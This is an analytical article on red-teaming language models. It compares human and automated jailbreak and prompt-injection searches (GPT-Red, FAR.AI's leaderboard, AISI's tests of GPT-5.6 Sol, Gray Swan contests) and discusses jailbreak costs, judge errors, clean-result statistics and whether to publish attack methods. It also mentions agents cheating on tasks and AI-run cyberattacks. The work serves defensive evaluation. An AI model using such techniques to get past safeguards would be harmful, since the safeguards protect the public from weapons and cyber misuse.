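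The two studies also group people differently. Nasr and colleagues' 100% is the combined result of a whole crowd, while Mulla and colleagues score each user separately. Pooling the Crucible users changes the result considerably. Together, those working by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and those using automation solved 29. Scoring the contest entrants separately leaves one person who beat the search and two who lost to it. Motivation probably differed too, since Crucible's users had no $8,000 prize to compete for, and half of them made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site.

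### Has the human lead lasted?

The search in the 2025 comparison used a general-purpose model that was not specially trained to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a model that was. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.5 to carry out prompt injection and other attacks, while the models it attacked learned to resist. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

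OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a human contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers on 13%. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the extra training. It did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write one attack without testing it first, and clearly better when it could query the target.

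The size of GPT-Red's lead depends on what the 13% measures. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it combined different people's attempts. If 13% is the share of scenarios that at least one person in the contest broke, GPT-Red is far ahead of the whole crowd. If it is the average success rate of a single human attack, the lead is much less impressive, because an attacker with a 13% chance on each independent attempt would break 84% of scenarios within 13 attempts. The second reading seems more likely, since Wallace and colleagues report average success rates and find that the human figure roughly matches GPT-5.5's rate for single attacks. In that case, nobody has shown that GPT-Red would beat a crowd's pooled attempts, which scored 100% in 2025.

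Another reason for caution is that OpenAI built GPT-Red, ran the test on its own copy of the contest and reported the result. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the company keeps GPT-Red internal. The tool GPT-Red uses to query a target can also return the target's word-by-word probabilities and feedback from judges, which ordinary attackers rarely see.

Even so, people have probably lost their lead over software when someone has already set up the scenario, chosen the goal and given the software many chances to test its attacks. The best individual in 2025 was only about two scenarios ahead of an untrained search, and GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker. When GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, they made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled.

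Software is also cheaper, at least for teams that don't have to train their own attacker. For *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experts about $20,000 for a total of 144 hours spent attacking a defence against prompt injection. That is roughly $139 an hour, while both AutoRISE runs together cost $116. The AutoRISE figure leaves out the researchers' own time, though, and few organisations could afford to train something like GPT-Red. The experts' results don't help rank people against software, because the main results in *Render Before Reading* combine their attacks with those of two automated attackers.

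People may still be better at finding kinds of failure that nobody has specified in advance. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not make GPT-Red better in every case, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not try. The contest could not test this because its organisers had fixed the scenarios beforehand.

GPT-5.6 would make a good target for such a test. OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of attempts on the contest scenarios. When OpenAI reran the attacks that people had written for the contest, they all failed, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and had no chance to adapt them. A new group of people, free to study GPT-5.6 and change tactics, could show whether training against software leaves a model open to attacks that the software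 never tried.

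## How are people and software combined, and does it help?

Red teams can usually use both people and software, and they can divide the work of inventing, varying, running and judging attacks in many ways. For DALL-E 3, people found the first prompts and GPT-4 wrote more like them. Perez and colleagues started with software, using it to find suspicious replies that people could then confirm.

### Microsoft's division of labour

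Microsoft's red team automated part of its work because it could no longer keep up by hand. The company was developing many more AI products, and the newer ones accepted images and sound or could use tools, which gave attackers more ways to attack them. The team's testers developed their one-off scripts into a free toolkit, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report that the team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and its Phi-3 models.

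A tester picks a target and supplies a goal or a set of prompts. PyRIT can then reword or translate the prompts, send them and score the replies. In a more elaborate mode, an attacker model holds the conversation and adapts each message to the target's last reply. PyRIT also stores every exchange, including the original prompt and the altered version the target received, so a tester who notices a strange reply can trace its cause.

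Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the conversational mode on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot over ten increasingly difficult levels. GPT-4o, as the attacker, got the passwords for the first four levels. A person had written its instructions, which included specific tactics to try. The trial shows that software can carry out a person's tactics, but not how far GPT-4o would have got without them.

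Microsoft still has people decide which risks matter most, design attacks on whole systems and judge subtle harms. The same language model might help a novelist or summarise patient records, and an invented detail could be harmless in the story but dangerous in the summary. A program that scores only the text of a reply would miss the difference. Microsoft also relies on people for specialist subjects such as chemical weapons, for languages that models handle poorly, and for the psychological effects of talking to an AI system. It has found that fairly simple attacks on a whole product are more likely to succeed than complex algorithms aimed at the model alone, so testers who understand the product have an advantage. These lessons also come from practice rather than test results.

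People also decide what counts as a failure. Microsoft's red team keeps a list of the ways AI agents can fail. After 12 months of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft added seven categories to the list. Software that graded agents against the old list would have had no category for those failures.

The choice of attacks, by contrast, is moving to software. In November, Microsoft (2025) announced new features for its AI Red Teaming Agent, a product that lets customers run PyRIT's attacks on their own systems. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the catalogue of attacks and scoring methods has grown faster than any tester can follow. In the newest systems, a tester describes the aim in ordinary language, and an AI agent picks, combines and runs the attacks, then writes up the findings. Whether this makes the testing worse depends on how much an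 expert's choices were improving it.

### An expert's choices against random ones

The most direct evidence comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that launched a public ranking of models' safeguards in July 2026. In the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues split known jailbreaks into 67 components and built software to combine them. Most components came from research papers, public code and online communities. The team adapted them instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team could test only a tiny sample.

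Software assembled 1,000 of the sampled attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, using components that tended to work in practice. The red-teamer had to spread the attacks evenly over the library's 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model. Both sets went through the same tests with the same judge, so the comparison of random and expert choices is fairly clean.

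The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Software and people also shared the work of writing them. For the more technical half, a jailbroken open model generated 450 requests, other models rated them, and staff narrowed them to 180. Two outside specialists then checked that each request made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and ordinary industrial questions overlap.

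Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, it was tried on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the domain's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72. The table counts each attack that was universal in at least one domain once, no matter how many domains it succeeded in, and counts attacks that differ by a single component separately. The costs are for random search only.

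| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200, if one exists |

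The expert's choices made a very large difference on the two weaker models. An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The difference in raw counts is smaller because the expert had half as many attacks. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Without an attack, the models would have refused nearly all of the 360 requests. When the team made each request plainly ten times, Grok answered 15 of them at least once and Gemini answered one. Neither set of attacks broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment can't show whether an expert's choices help against stronger safeguards.

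Saving the expert's choices in software also lets the team rerun them on each new model. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse.

### More successes, but perhaps no new weaknesses

Timm and colleagues think the expert found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses rather than more weaknesses. They ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini by how often attacks succeeded, and the random and expert-guided rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order).

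That correlation shows both sets of attacks worked best on the same models and subjects. It is weaker evidence that they exploited the same flaws, since two unrelated tricks could both work best on chemistry questions. The expert also had little chance to find anything new, because every attack had to come from the same 67 components. An expert who could write new attacks might have found other weaknesses or wasted time on ideas that failed.

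Much of the expert's advantage came from leaving out components that didn't help. Timm and colleagues used the random attacks to estimate how much each component raised or lowered the success rate. The five components that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out either made almost no difference or lowered it.

A program could learn much of this itself. It could run a batch of random attacks, estimate each component's effect as the researchers did, and use the helpful components more often in the next batch. AutoRedTeamer, described earlier, keeps a similar record of which methods have worked. FAR.AI's random search kept no such record, so the gap between 6.3% and 77% measures an expert's advantage over software that doesn't learn from its results. The advantage over a search that learns is probably smaller and could disappear.

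FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say that running an adaptive search for every combination and request would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The random search also relied on human work, because people had invented most of its components and FAR.AI's staff had adapted them.

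### People checking the judge

FAR.AI also used people to check its automated judge, which scored each reply on how fully it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Five members of the red team labelled 600 replies, including many that the judge had not flagged. They disagreed with the judge on 84 replies, which reviewers then read again without knowing either verdict. The reviewers sided with the judge over the first human label in 18 of these cases.

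After those corrections, the judge agreed with people on 89% of the replies. It flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes. Scattered false alarms are very unlikely to make an attack look universal, because a universal attack has to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests (75%). Missed successes matter more, because if the judge misses 23.6% of them evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score only about 69%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

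The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. They can't have been that even, since the judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good biological safeguards than it appears. The estimate of a third also has a wide margin of error because it is based on 60 real successes.

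The human reviewers were red-teaming specialists, not chemists or biologists. They checked whether a reply was detailed enough for an expert to assess, but did not establish that it was correct. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the replies would have helped an attacker.

### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of running the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked across every domain tested. The paper doesn't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

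The announcement also gives a price of $24 for a universal jailbreak of Grok in the cyber domain alone, while a second calculation in the paper puts it at $206. The higher figure assumes an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and tests it on about 100 requests to confirm it is reliable. It also accounts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks. Excluding biology, this method puts the cost of a jailbreak at $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the cheap first round of eight requests would pay several times as much. The models rank in the same order under all of these calculations, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

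All of the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also exclude the expert's pay, and Timm and colleagues give no price for the expert-guided attacks, so the results don't show that adding an expert saves money. An attacker who needs one jailbreak for Grok would save at most about $58 on average, enough for 25 minutes of an expert's time at the $139 an hour paid for *Render Before Reading*. A developer, however, wants to find as many failing combinations as possible, and 500 expert choices uncovered six times as many on Grok as 1,000 random ones.

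### A minimum standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of the attacks in the library reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. Other developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, so the developer of a model that fails could have added the missing protection.

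Passing proves much less, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting the standard with several independent layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. For example, a developer can filter inputs and outputs and monitor the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

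Such a requirement would give developers a strong reason to train their models against the 67 components. This would fix some real weaknesses, but passing would gradually come to indicate familiarity with the test. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back and will revise the standard as methods change. Each revision will need attacks that developers have not seen.

### Turning contest attacks into tests

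Public contests are one source of new attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs a website, the Arena, where people compete to break AI models without knowing which ones they are attacking. The company then uses their attacks to test other models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on its safety tests, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. CAISI analysed one of these contests, on hijacking agents, with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, partly to improve later security tests.

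The November 2026 contest drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days. That is an average of over 1,200 messages each, so some entrants were probably also using software. Only 1,179 entrants, about a quarter, broke any model. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of all messages. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

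A contest attack is useful as a test only if it can work on models other than the one it first broke. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the Arena's results, Zou (2025) said that 15–50% of attacks transfer to other models. That is high enough to make old attacks worth keeping, but a new model could resist most of them just by being different from the models that people attacked. If only 15% transfer, about 85% of saved attacks would fail on a new model that was no safer than the old ones.

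Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. Some benchmarks involve no attacker, such as one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. iAfrica reports that prompt injection attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

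The tracker's figures are hard to compare because the benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Argon scores 2.3% on prompt injection, but the 1.4% is the chance of a break in one attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 19% of the time. Even with equal numbers of attempts, the figures would not rank the two models, because the benchmarks test different safeguards.

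Gray Swan has a commercial interest in what the contests find, because alarming results help to sell two of its products. One is Shade, an automated testing product that the company builds the attacks into, according to its page *Find AI Failures Before They Find You*. The other is Cygnal, a filter that the company says it trained on attacks that reliably work against leading models. On the same page, the company advertises more than 23,000 testers, about five times as many as took part in the November contest.

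A less obvious conflict comes from Gray Swan's work for model developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers their safety teams a continuous stream of attacks for designing safeguards and training models. A developer that buys this service might score better on the tracker because its model has trained on similar attacks, even if the exact test items stay private. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt injection result, so that partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good score. Gray Swan could publish which developers had received contest attacks before it tested their models, so that readers could check whether those developers had an advantage.

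### The comparison nobody has made

None of the studies described so far compared people alone, software alone and both together on the same budget against the same models. FAR.AI came closest, but it had no group of people working without its software. Nasr and colleagues never had their crowd and their search work together. The main results in *Render Before Reading* don't separate the experts' attacks from the automated ones.

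In the Crucible data, people who combined typing with scripts did better than people who only typed, but worse than those who used scripts alone. Because users chose their own methods, these results don't establish that typing gets in the way of automation. Some users may have started typing only after a script had failed, which would put more of the hard cases in the combined group.

A fair trial could give experts, software and a combined group $5,000 each per model, roughly what FAR.AI's random search of Gemini cost. This would pay for about 36 hours of an expert's time at $139 an hour, or about 1,000 random attacks like FAR.AI's. The combined group would split the money, perhaps into 18 hours and 500 attacks. The software should be able to learn from its results, and the experts should be free to write attacks not in any library.

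The organisers would randomly assign testers to groups and rerun every attack reported as successful the same number of times. Reviewers who didn't know which group had produced an attack would then judge the replies and sort the successful attacks by the weakness they exploited.

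## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

A single working jailbreak proves a model has a weakness. Others can rerun it, so the main remaining doubt is whether the judge was right to call the reply harmful. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because the model may be robust or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on how common working attacks are, but only among the kinds of attack they sampled.

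### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of the attacks in some collection work, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value still allowed is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n attempts without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n.

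Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and none was universal, so they can be 95% confident that universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of the attacks their software could have drawn. The software could have built more than 100 million different attacks, so a rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. At that rate, someone who drew another 1,000 attacks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

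The limit is even looser for any one type of attack. FAR.AI spread its random sample evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 attacks each. Forty-three failures only rule out a success rate above about 7%, so one of the strategies could still work fairly often.

The rule assumes that the draws are random and independent, and that the judge missed no successes. It doesn't apply to the 500 attacks that FAR.AI's expert specified, because the expert chose them deliberately. An expert's failed attacks may be stronger evidence than random failed attacks, but there is no formula for how much stronger.

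Whether a red team finds anything also depends on what it counts as a success. An attack that worked on half of the harmful requests in a domain could be dangerous, but it would not have counted as universal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 either. Yet the US government had shut down access to that model days after its launch because of an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

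The rule's biggest limitation is that it covers only attacks the testers could have sampled. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, so even a million failed attempts in its search would put no upper bound on how often adaptive attacks succeed.

### How much a clean result should change your mind

How far a clean result should lower your estimate of the risk depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if there was one. If you start with a probability P that a universal jailbreak exists, and the search had a chance d of finding it, the probability after a clean result is

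P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd)

It makes sense to start with a high probability, P, that the system can be jailbroken. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, that every frontier system the institute had tested could be. If P starts at 95%, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 90% if the search had an even chance of finding a jailbreak that existed. Lowering P to 50% would take a search with about a 95% chance of finding one.

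Nobody knows d exactly, but testers can check that a search works by running it on other models. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its failure against Sol wasn't due to faulty software. Those successes don't show that the search could find a weakness in a much better defended model.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July 2026. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had made the same model help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he was pointing out a weakness that his own organisation's testing had missed.

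The finding appears to be older than the article. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes several rounds of testing by AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model used tools to find software flaws and develop attacks on them. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to perform as well as before on public tests of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

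AISI lists no separate report on Sol's safeguards among its blog posts, so OpenAI's summary is the most direct account available. OpenAI also describes its own automated search and the tests that four private firms ran.

| Tester | Access | Reported effort | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Public programming interface | 1,500 fixed attacks | Written answers in five domains | No universal jailbreak |
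| AISI | Exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live filter verdicts | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Cyber, including long tasks with tools | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| OpenAI's software | OpenAI's own system | Over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips | Universal jailbreaks, measured on cyber tasks | Best attack solved 10% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
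| Four private firms | The monitor's reasoning and live filter verdicts | More than a month | Cyber and biology | Unspecified findings, all addressed before launch |

FAR.AI and AISI could both be right, because they tested different things. FAR.AI sent one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and scored the written reply. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on enough separate requests, whereas Davies uses the term for one that gets a user through a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. OpenAI considers the second kind the more serious threat in cybersecurity, where it expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of turns.

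The testers also attacked Sol at different times. AISI's reported jailbreaks came before launch, and FAR.AI's tests came afterwards, when OpenAI had already worked on blocking those jailbreaks. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

Adaptation probably mattered more. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective. The adaptive methods they left out include one that AISI announced in February 2026 as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. OpenAI doesn't disclose which methods AISI used on Sol.

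Red teams had also reached different results on the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, while The Decoder reports that AISI found one that got past its cyber safeguards.

OpenAI ran the best automated jailbreak from its own search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. The 0% is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped that attack, but it is not an estimate of how often a different attack would succeed.

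### The "security theater" objection

A developer that wants a red team to find nothing can order a weak or narrow test. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming can become "security theater", a display that reassures regulators and the public without making anyone much safer.

They argue in part that the aims are often vague. In the six early exercises they compared, organisers more often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general than for a particular danger. The organisers did this partly to encourage variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get. More difficult risks may have gone untested. If a report on such an exercise lists no failures in biology, readers can't tell whether the safeguards worked or nobody tested them.

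All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflict of interest, while outsiders might recommend it but often have no power to enforce it. Developers also tended to give few details of their fixes, which made it hard to judge whether they had dealt with the problems.

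The criticism of vague aims and poor reporting is convincing. The absence of blocked releases is weaker evidence, because Feffer and colleagues found their six cases through public reports and news stories. A company that dropped a model after bad red-teaming results would have had little reason to publish a report. Fixing a flaw and then releasing the model can also be the right decision.

Feffer and colleagues found that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They describe the evaluations they surveyed as "necessary but perhaps insufficient" tests of safety. The Sol case supports this view, since AISI's attacks gave OpenAI specific jailbreaks to block. OpenAI also told the public that AISI had succeeded in every round, which it probably would not have done if the exercise had been only for show.

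### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

An organisation can answer much of the "security theater" objection by deciding before the test what it will do with the results. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle first, including which version of the system the team will attack, what counts as success, and how much risk is acceptable. They also want each fix to have someone responsible for it and a plan for checking that it works.

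For example, a developer could commit to delaying a launch if an outside team finds a universal cyber jailbreak within 100 hours, and to giving the team another 100 hours after any fix. A clean result would then mean that the team had searched for 100 hours without finding such a jailbreak. The number of hours would still be a judgement, but outsiders could argue about it before the developer had a launch date to protect.

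A developer can also include the red team's findings in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. In a safety case, a red team's failure to find jailbreaks can support the claim that they are hard to find, but other evidence has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's account of Sol only partly meets this standard. The company says that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It also relies on monitoring and account bans to stop attackers who get through once. OpenAI used an internal report on the safeguards in deciding to launch, but its public description of them gives no minimum time for finding a jailbreak. AISI often needed only hours, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI considered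 that good enough.

Safety concerns sometimes delay a launch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions a leading developer that recently postponed a release until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, though the paper doesn't connect the decision to a red team's findings.

### What makes a clean result worth more

"No jailbreak found" means little unless the testers also report how hard they looked. In a talk, Davies reported how long it took to break each system, which can show progress even when every system eventually breaks. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He also reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so one overall figure for a model can hide a large difference between subjects.

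When a red team finds nothing, it can report a lower limit on the time needed to find an attack, such as "no universal jailbreak in 74 hours". That limit depends on the team, since one that has attacked a company's earlier models may be much faster than a newcomer. It also doesn't apply to copying a known method, which may take someone minutes even if experts needed seven hours to develop it.

FAR.AI reported its effort on Sol in detail, including the number of attacks, the thresholds for success and the week of testing. OpenAI reported its computing time but not the number of distinct attacks its software tried, and it says only that AISI's jailbreaks "often" took hours. The missing figures for AISI matter less because AISI found jailbreaks. If AISI had found nothing, readers would have needed to know how many people had tried and for how long.

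FAR.AI's result also belongs to the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI updated in August.

FAR.AI's expert was experienced but could not write new attacks or tailor them to Sol. The four private firms knew OpenAI's systems well because they had worked on many earlier launches. That knowledge makes their failed attacks more informative, but their long business relationship with OpenAI may make them less independent.

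FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, although it published unfavourable results about two of the four it ranked. AISI, a government body, has less commercial interest in the outcome. But the public account of its work on Sol comes from OpenAI and leaves out the number of rounds and the number of jailbreaks found.

AISI had grey-box access, meaning it could see part of the system's inner workings. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the filters' verdicts as it worked, which would have helped it understand why an attack had failed. Ordinary attackers can't see any of this, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. If AISI had found nothing with this access, the result would have been much more reassuring than FAR.AI's failure through the public interface.

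FAR.AI's search found no jailbreaks for Sol, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate a lower limit of $14,200 per jailbreak. This is what each jailbreak would have cost if the search had found three.

The $14,200 estimate for Sol depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many random attacks at the same average cost per attack and still found nothing, the estimate would have doubled with no change to Sol. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 in biology have the same estimate, so it can't show which of them is better defended. It is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a successful attack, so a lucky attacker could pay far less.

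More importantly, a real attacker doesn't have to search at random. The experts in *Render Before Reading* were paid $139 an hour, and at that rate $14,200 would buy about 100 hours of work. AISI often broke Sol within hours, although it had access that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

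## Does publishing attack methods help defenders or attackers more?

An expert may need hours to find a jailbreak that someone else can copy in a minute. Publishing it saves attackers that work, but also lets other developers check whether their models have the same flaw. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the researcher publishes, and people who disagree about publication are often thinking of different kinds of material.

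### Six things a researcher can publish

| Item | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a flaw exists | A reason to test, and to doubt claims of safety | Confidence that a search could succeed |
| Its general class | A kind of input to test and train against | A direction to try |
| The search method | A way to test other models and later versions | A plan they still have to build |
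| The code | A test they can run at once | The same test, ready to run |
| Working prompts | Proof, and examples for training a filter | Something to copy |
| The harmful outputs | Evidence of how serious the failure is | The dangerous information itself |

OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol but disclosed little else about them. Customers learned that the safeguards could fail, but the report gave attackers almost nothing they could use. Nasr and colleagues disclosed much more in their study of 12 defences, including how their searches worked and samples of successful attacks.

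Once published, a model's harmful outputs stay dangerous even after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, would still be available. The outputs also reveal little about how the attack worked, so most defenders don't need them.

Software such as AutoRedTeamer can now turn ideas from new jailbreak papers into working attacks. Withholding the code when publishing a method therefore probably delays a capable attacker less than it would have a few years ago.

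Researchers can also choose who sees each item and when. They might give working prompts to the developer, share code with a few colleagues and tell the public only the general class of attack. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) suggests that developers send their red-teaming results and a log of their fixes to a central body, which would decide what to disclose more widely.

### The case for publishing

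Open testing exposes defences that don't work. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that rely on wording alone. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time. In the study's main results, a search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human contestants found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

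Nasr and colleagues got a similar result for RPO, a defence against jailbreaks that adds an optimised prompt. One of their automated attacks succeeded 98% of the time and another 96%. A company that had read only the original evaluations might have trusted any of these defences with customers' data. They argue that future work on defences must consider attacks as strong as theirs to make convincing claims of robustness. Other teams can do that more easily when the attacks are public.

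Nasr and colleagues also say that they invented no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. This strengthens the case for publishing their work, because the paper gave skilled attackers little they lacked. Computer security has long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works. A defence that fails as soon as someone studies it was relying mostly on secrecy.

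Attackers may also have the methods already. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that people share some jailbreaks widely online and keep others secret so that developers can't block them. If criminals are trading a method among themselves, a researcher who stays silent mainly keeps it from developers.

Secrecy would hurt smaller developers most. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. A start-up that builds a product on a downloaded model doesn't get this information and has to learn from open research. But publishing an attack doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the flaw. FAR.AI broke two of four leading models with largely public techniques,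 and one of the two was Google's.

### The case for holding back

FAR.AI spent an average of $278 on random search for each universal jailbreak it found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing and doesn't need to understand how it works. Until the developer blocks it, every reader can use it, including people who would never have paid for the search or known how to run it.

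A published attack can keep working indefinitely on a model that anyone can download, because nobody has to switch when the developer releases a safer version. The Spokesman-Review describes a tool called Heretic that strips the safeguards from such models with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the newspaper that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. He has security services to sell, but the general point doesn't depend on his word, because once someone has put the difficult mathematics into a program, other people can use it without knowing any.

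Tools for attacking ordinary computer networks offer a parallel. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had run attacks largely through AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including individuals. Publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the software that organises these attacks, which saves each new attacker from having to build it. The timing doesn't prove that free tools caused the spread, because better models would have made such attacks easier anyway.

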